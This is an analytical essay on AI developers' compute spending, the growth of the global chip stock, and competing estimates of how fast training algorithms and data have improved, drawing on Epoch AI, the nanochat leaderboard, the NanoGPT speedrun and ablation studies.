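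Research probably takes less than 60% of Anthropic's computing now. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, and it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing, compared with 63 cents in 2025. Higher prices or more efficient models could explain some of the change, but a larger share of the chips is almost certainly being used to serve customers. If so, Anthropic's research computing has grown less than fourfold a year.

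Companies with fewer customers spend most of their computing money on research. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which presents Epoch AI's data, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $0.19 billion on computing, $0.18 billion of it on research. Minimax, another Chinese developer, spent $0.18 billion on computing, $0.14 billion of it on research.

### The cost of staff

Nobody outside these companies has a reliable figure for the share of their spending that goes to researchers, but their accounts show the most it could be. Computing made up about 70% of Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025, which leaves about 30% for staff and everything else. That remainder was 43% at Minimax and 39% at Z.ai.

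The result is similar for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Subtracting computing leaves $7.7 billion, of which $2.0 billion was an accounting charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The remaining $5.7 billion, about a third of the total, covered all employees' pay, offices, marketing and other costs, so researchers' pay was only part of it.

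Staff numbers are growing more slowly than computing budgets. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports Epoch AI's counts, in which OpenAI's workforce grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's 3-fold. Dividing growth in computing spending by growth in staff shows spending per employee rising about 1.8-fold a year at OpenAI and 1.3-fold at Anthropic. The counts include sales and support staff, so they are only a loose guide to how much computing each researcher has. But they suggest that people and computing are growing at different rates, which a single figure for "investment in AI" would not show.

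### Commitments are not spending

News reports often quote much larger sums. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, but it hasn't spent that money yet. According to Sacra, about half falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic has $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, about 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because the company can buy more computing power at short notice, as it did that summer.

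Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. By late 2026, the gap in spending had narrowed a great deal, with OpenAI on course to spend $50 billion that year and Anthropic spending at a rate of $40 billion a year.

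### Why GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each whole-numbered GPT before it had used about 100 times as much computing as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, a million times what it took to train GPT-2. Some people took GPT-5's smaller training run as a sign that adding computing had stopped improving models.

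Epoch AI has a better explanation, based on how developers divided computing power between two stages of training. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, so that tripling its computing power became at least as useful as tripling the computing power for pretraining.

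Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and help at least as much as tripling the pretraining, which would cost another $400 million. The developer could instead keep the same performance and cut pretraining to about $20 million, reducing the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

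OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Post-training at that scale takes a lot of specially made training data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Counting the experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5.

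This explanation relies on outsiders' estimates, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as making GPT-5 cheap to run. But it fits what happened with other models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year, whereas the trend of 5-fold growth a year implies a 56-fold increase over the same period.

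Both rates are correct because they describe different models. The 5-fold trend follows the models that took the most computing power, which weren't always the most capable. For example, Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Anyone who uses the 5-fold rate to explain the progress of the best models between 2023 and 2025 will therefore underestimate how much of it came from better methods.

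The saving was temporary because developers were, by one estimate, increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training grows to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of pretraining in Epoch AI's example. From then on, tripling post-training costs about as much as tripling pretraining, so a much better model requires a much bigger run. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026 is consistent with a return to larger pretraining runs, though better data and methods would also lower the loss.

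### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the whole industry's computing power by adding up the chips that manufacturers sell, whereas figures for training runs and research budgets cover single companies. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two H100s, even if its memory is no faster.

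The drop in sales growth mentioned earlier, from about 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since, is measured in these units. Sales add to the stock of computing power, and developers can use the whole stock, so the drop does not necessarily mean an equally sharp slowdown in supply. The following table applies Epoch AI's two growth rates to an invented starting point of 1 and ignores older chips and any that owners retire.

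| Year | Chips sold | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

The stock's growth rate falls more gradually than that of sales and approaches the same 2.5-fold a year. The amount of computing added still rises every year. In this example, the industry adds more in 2026 than it had accumulated in all previous years.

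The 6-fold growth was unusual. Epoch AI attributes it to the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia had just released the H100. Growth appears to be slowing if the trend line starts in early 2023, but steady if it starts in 2024. The 2024 start is the better guide to the present, since nothing suggests that the rush will happen again.

Better chips account for a larger share of growth in the industry's total computing power than in the computing power used for the largest training runs. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold. Better chips then account for 44% of the doublings in computing power sold, about twice their share for the largest training runs.

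The computing power available to OpenAI and Anthropic is also growing faster than the total stock of AI computing power, so their share is rising. Epoch AI reports forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year before. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, that suggests about 4-fold growth in H100-equivalents. But as of May 2026, the frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

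Chips therefore don't currently limit the size of a single final training run. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. That is the amount of computation GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the old pattern. A company that trains smaller models than it could is choosing to use its chips for experiments and customers.

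The largest training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a while, but not indefinitely. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, so the share of the world's AI chips that the largest run needs roughly doubles each year, unless developers also train for longer.

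## Estimating how fast software improves

No one publishes a price or a sales figure for better algorithms, so researchers infer software progress from how models perform. The basic method holds capability fixed:

1. Choose a test, and a score that some model has already reached.
2. Estimate the training compute of the first model to reach it.
3. Find the later model that reached the same score with the least compute.
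4. Convert the saving into a yearly rate.

Yearly factor = (first model's compute / later model's compute)^(1/years between them)

If a model matches a three-year-old score with 27 times less compute, software has improved 3-fold a year.

### AlexNet and its successors

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, with five guesses allowed per photograph, as their fixed score. They trained AlexNet and a series of newer networks, mostly from public code, and calculated how much computation each one needed to reach that score. To do this, they multiplied the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs in one pass through the training set and by the number of passes.

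| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11-fold | 0.38-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much computation as AlexNet on each pass through the training data, but needed only one-eleventh as many passes to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the computation needed to reach that accuracy had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

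Small choices changed the result considerably. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the estimated saving would have been 30-fold. Reducing the size of the training adjustments more smoothly often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency 2- to 4-fold.

The rate also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, or 3.9-fold a year. Estimates also vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used a statistical model of many image recognition systems, and attributed about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. It estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

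### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per device, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model with a slightly higher score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as concluding that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

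The score is CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two models with equal CORE scores may differ on anything those tests leave out.

The 2.5-fold figure is a fall in price, so it includes the effect of cheaper chips. Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, attributes the gain to better hardware, better algorithms, better data and code that uses the chips more fully, but doesn't divide it among them. Two other people have tried to estimate how much each contributed.

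| Source of the saving | Byrnes | Gundlach |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| Better algorithms | 5-fold | not separated |
| Better data | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Total | 600-fold | about 70-fold |

Byrnes (2026) offers the first split as a rough guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, to check whether the 600-fold fall fits the view that algorithms improve slowly. The hardware factor is Epoch AI's figure of 30% a year compounded over seven years, and the other factors are judgements.

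The totals differ because Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* covers an earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. The 3-fold gain that Gundlach attributes to data comes partly from using it better, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and the replication didn't. The cost of replicating GPT-2 fell another 9-fold from 2024 to January 2026 on the same type of chip, so nearly all of that fall came from software and better use of the chips.

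The two hardware factors should be closer than they look, because Gundlach's calculation uses the H100's 8-bit speed (1,979 trillion operations a second) but the TPU's 16-bit speed (420 trillion). With 16-bit speeds for both, hardware's contribution is about 5.5-fold, close to Byrnes's figure, and the remaining factor, attributed to better use of the chips, rises to about 4-fold.

We can check Karpathy's $73 run in the same way:

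- **Hardware.** The TPU device gave 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 gives 9.9 × 10¹⁴ for about $3. A dollar therefore bought 6.3 times as much peak speed.
- **Computation.** GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. If OpenAI trained it on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, that took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The documentation of *nanochat*, Karpathy's open project for training small language models, puts the new model at about 4 × 10¹⁹, which is 22 times less.
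- **Use of the chips.** Dividing 600 by 6.3 and by 22 leaves about 4.

The main weakness of this estimate is the uncertain figure of 100 billion tokens, equal to about ten passes through GPT-2's training text. OpenAI didn't publish the number of passes, and other papers give 12, 20 or 100. We can rule out 100, because it would have taken more computation than the 32 devices could do in a week at full speed. With 20 passes, the saving in computation rises to 48-fold and the gain from better use of the chips falls to about 2-fold.

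Only the saving in computation counts as software progress. On these figures, the computation needed fell 22- to 48-fold over seven years, or 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. That is about the same rate as for AlexNet and well below the 2.5-fold annual fall in price. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, which also works out to 1.7-fold a year.

### The record since January

The *nanochat* project keeps a leaderboard of the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on eight H100s.

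| Date (2026) | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 | Starting point |
| February 2 | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| February 5 | 2.76 | More text processed between adjustments |
| March 4 | 2.02 | New training data, Nvidia's ClimbMix |
| March | 1.80 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| March 14 | 1.65 | Further changes found by an AI agent |

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes on a smaller model in two days and kept about 20, which also worked on the larger one. METR (2026) lists the speed-up among examples of AI agents contributing to research on their own. The 1.65-hour record comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. At $24 an hour for the eight chips, that run costs about $40, nearly 1,100 times less than in 2019.

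The training time fell 1.8-fold in 44 days, and the new data accounted for about half of that gain, measured in doublings. At the same pace, the improvement over a full year would be 160-fold. That pace was unlikely to last, because people had only just begun to compete on this score and the easiest savings came first.

An older contest shows how much the estimated yearly gain depends on the period chosen. Its entrants train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss, also on eight H100s. The record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Gundlach estimates that almost all of the gain came from doing less computation, and puts the gain at roughly 30-fold by 2026. Over the contest's two years, that is more than 5-fold a year. But the starting design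 dated from 2019, and some early gains came from adding techniques that researchers had published between then and the start of the contest. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year. The contest fixes the training data, so this figure excludes gains from better data.

### Fitting a statistical model to many systems

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody retrains frontier models to see how cheaply it can be done. For larger models, researchers have to use the ones developers have already trained, which differ in size, data and date. One approach is to fit an equation that separates the effects of each.

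*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data:

Loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants chosen by computer to give the best fit. To represent software progress, the equation replaces N and D with effective values that grow by a constant percentage each year, so a 2020 model performs as if it had more parameters and data than a 2015 model of the same size. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add. If software doubles effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

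The estimate was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. This range appears to be the source of the "roughly 2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After a later update to the data, the interval widened to 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The equation covers only pretraining and can't separate better algorithms from better data. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach the same performance, though no comparison in the data shows a reduction that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed 58% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

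The study also looked for a one-off change of pace. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but splitting the data at other years between 2016 and 2020 showed only slight differences. That isn't strong evidence of a speed-up, although the data were too noisy to detect a small one.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, the fit attributes part of their lead to compute and understates software progress. It overstates progress if they instead use more compute to make up for worse methods. Epoch AI reports a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill suggesting that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

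That assumption is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated separate effects for each major developer, using 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025. By its estimates, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Within a company, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. After separating out the developer effects, progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.4-fold a year.

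Ho and colleagues avoided the problem differently. They used capability scores from the method behind the ECI, on its original scale, and this equation:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the software. Models of different sizes within the same family share their algorithms and data, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

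The estimate of k comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, because k appears in an exponent, where a small difference has a large effect. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold a year.

### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The other approach needs no equation linking compute to capability. It extends the AlexNet method to many scores at once. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and drew a line through them. The slope gives the yearly saving.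 These are some of the lines:

| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

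The median slope across all the lines is 16-fold a year. The average slope, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, is about 60-fold. Scher's best guess, which also took other evidence into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The 30,000-fold line overstates software progress because it begins with Grok 3, a very large model that xAI built using a lot of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, and software hadn't improved that much in a week. A critic argued that a few such models explained the whole result, but when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median didn't change. The critic then accepted that 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast a 13-fold reduction in compute over the following year.

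A comparison of two models from the same developer also supports a high rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model uses many more tokens to answer, so it costs more to run. The lines don't include this cost, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are.

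The method assumes that the compute estimates are accurate and that a score means the same for old and new models, but neither assumption is quite true. Each line follows the models that used the least compute, so it tends to pick models with underestimated compute. Two suspect entries in the database raised an early version of Scher's result to 200-fold. Newer models have also had more training on the kinds of tasks in the index, and hardly anyone was training for some of those tasks in 2023.

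Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on their own capability scores and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10-fold. They considered the approach unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher fairly objects that their preferred figure depends on even fewer models.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, different methods give different estimates of progress even for the same models. Progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold, but the least compute that any major developer needed for a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The data cover about two years, so these two declines in compute work out to very roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. They are larger than the shared progress because the model that needs the least compute at a given time has advantages, such as an unusually efficient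 developer and perhaps some luck, that the shared trend averages out.

### Why catching up costs less than getting there first

Scher's estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known result falls. Catch-up progress is usually faster than progress at the frontier.

Developers can distil a small model from a large one, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²³ to distil it into a small one. The small model appears to need 100 times less compute. But making both takes slightly more compute than making the large one alone, and nobody could have made the small model first. If ten developers each distil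 a small model from the same large one, and its compute is split equally among them, each small model accounts for 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9 times less than the large model.

Knowing that something is possible also helps. The first developer has to try approaches that fail, while later ones can concentrate on what worked, especially if the methods leak or appear in a paper. The first developer may also overspend to get the result sooner, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 3. Later developers have more reason to look for savings.

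The fixed-capability method can also understate progress, because it misses the savings made before anyone reached the score. Hernandez and Brown point out that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute.

The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how soon other companies, or criminals, could afford to train a model as capable as today's best, and 10- to 20-fold a year is a reasonable guess. The rate at the frontier is probably lower. Epoch AI's simplest check compares two OpenAI models that took the same training compute, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, and finds progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. Epoch's best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but this estimate doesn't separate catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. *Efficiency vs Capability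 in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year, but gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

The choice determines whether software or compute appears to matter more. Training compute for the largest models grows 5-fold a year. If software progress is 2.7-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and software provides 38% of the doublings. If it is 10-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold and software provides 59%. Multiplying 5 by Scher's 60 to get 300-fold would count some compute twice, because part of the 60-fold saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model.

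## Why estimates of software progress disagree

The estimates so far run from about 1.6-fold a year for GPT-2 to 60-fold for Scher's weighted average. Noise explains some of the spread, but the methods also measure different things. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose best guess is 10-fold a year, points out that such high rates look odd. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year software would have become about a million times more efficient in between, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

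### Removing innovations one at a time

One of the large estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose statistical fit implied a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT take that figure to cover 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they use experiments to try to account for it in terms of individual advances.

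In an ablation experiment, researchers started with a modern language model of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The loss they chose, 5.3, corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so all of these models were very weak.

| Modern choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
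| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

The savings overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss predicted by multiplying the separate results. Reverting fully to the kind of network that preceded today's designs reduced efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with a prediction of 21.7-fold. The group likens reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the engine matters.

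Some advances are hard to test on such small models, so the group borrowed estimates for them from other papers: 2-fold for sparse models, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

### Savings that grow with compute

They attribute the missing factor to a few innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger, the most important being the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

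A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The summary has to retain any useful information from an early token through every later update. A Transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, computes each prediction directly from all the earlier tokens in its input, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Almost all current language models are Transformers.

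The group trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. Text is partly unpredictable, so they assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9. For the rest of the loss, with C as training compute, they fitted these curves:

- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the removable part of the loss by 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the Transformer's compute that grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute (10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4).

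| Point of comparison | Compute saved by the Transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29-fold |
| Compute typical of notable models in 2017 | 77-fold |
| Compute typical of notable models in 2023 | 352-fold |

The first two rows are within or close to the range of the experiments, and the last two are extrapolations. The 352-fold figure also assumes that developers were still dividing compute between parameters and data in a way that later proved wasteful.

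That division of compute between model size and data is the second innovation whose value depends on scale. In 2020, a group led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, recommended spending most extra compute on a bigger model. With 100 times more compute, this meant using about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow equally, by 10 times each. Switching to the 2022 recommendation makes little difference at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of 2023, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

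Multiplying 352 by 3.7, and then by 2.6 for everything that doesn't depend on scale, gives a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes provide 88% of that total. It would still have to be 6.5 times as large to reach 22,000. Better data and innovations the group didn't test could account for some of the gap.

The estimated saving depends heavily on the amount of compute. The first version of the work, from November 2025, extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which MIT FutureTech, the group's laboratory, describes as the frontier of 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the saving as 21,400-fold at that scale, but only 155-fold for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 21,400 figure is close to 22,000 partly by luck, because the two refer to different years.

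Measured software progress can therefore continue when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a developer keeps the same sparse Transformer design and increases training compute 4.1-fold a year, the average for notable models. Measured against an LSTM, the design's efficiency rises 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it is always 2-fold better, so progress is zero. (Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of sparse models also grows with compute, so the second figure may be too low.)

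### How far the experiments reach

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest LSTMs in the experiments were trained with roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the headline total applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, and the curves are held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

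Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which is tiny by industry standards, so someone with more computing power could settle much of this uncertainty.

The statistical studies can't settle whether an innovation's compute savings depend on scale, because most of them assume that it saves the same fraction at every scale. Ho and colleagues wanted to test that assumption but didn't have suitable models covering a wide enough range of training compute. I trust the direction of the MIT result, which fits measurements by other groups, much more than the 3,360 figure.

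### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, gives a separate estimate for small models. Entrants' models may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, and the clock stops when the loss reaches 3.28. By METR's count, 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time 31-fold to 1.43 minutes.

METR classified the records by where their techniques came from, which helps to date the progress. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from researchers outside the contest, often years earlier. This supports spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, as Gundlach does in estimating progress at 1.6-fold a year. Parker Whitfill's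 separate analysis gives an annual rate of 1.6- to 1.7-fold.

The MIT experiments also imply about 1.6-fold a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but they agree less well with the speedrun over 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. For that period, the MIT results predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun suggests 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on small models and that the MIT group missed some real innovations.

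Gundlach added a rough allowance for better data, which the contest excludes, and for better use of data. This raised the estimated rate to 2.2-fold a year.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of specially generated mathematics, code and questions. Beren compares the difference to intensive coaching for an exam, which greatly raises a pupil's score without making the pupil learn any faster.

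Beren offered this as a judgement from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of this test for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

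Over the six years, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the MIT experiments, multiplying the separate savings overstates the total, in this case giving 44-fold.

The split probably differs for frontier models, but it is hard to say in which direction. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering helps them more. Forethought cites a paper that found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Many changes to model design also matter mainly because they stop large training runs from failing, which an experiment on small models can't detect. On the other hand, Patel and Han used only public text, nearly all of it from the web. They left out the synthetic data, expert-written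 answers and practice environments for reinforcement learning that developers now spend billions of dollars on.

Estimates disagree partly because the studies measure different things. The MIT group and the speedrun measure loss on fixed text, so their results can't reflect improvements in training data. Benchmark scores can, especially when developers choose data to suit the benchmark. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the field was 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro but 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, as you would expect if developers had been concentrating on mathematics. Better data probably accounts for most of the recent progress on benchmarks, but a smaller share of the progress in predicting text.

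### When developers choose their own compute

Many of the statistical estimates also rest on the false assumption that all developers have equally good software. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains why developers with better methods might use less data. If Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data, Anthropic has less reason to pay for more. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimates attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

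Whitfill simulated the effect with true progress set at 45% a year. A correlation of −0.5 between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its training sets raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that estimates of software progress are too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, though the result wasn't statistically significant.

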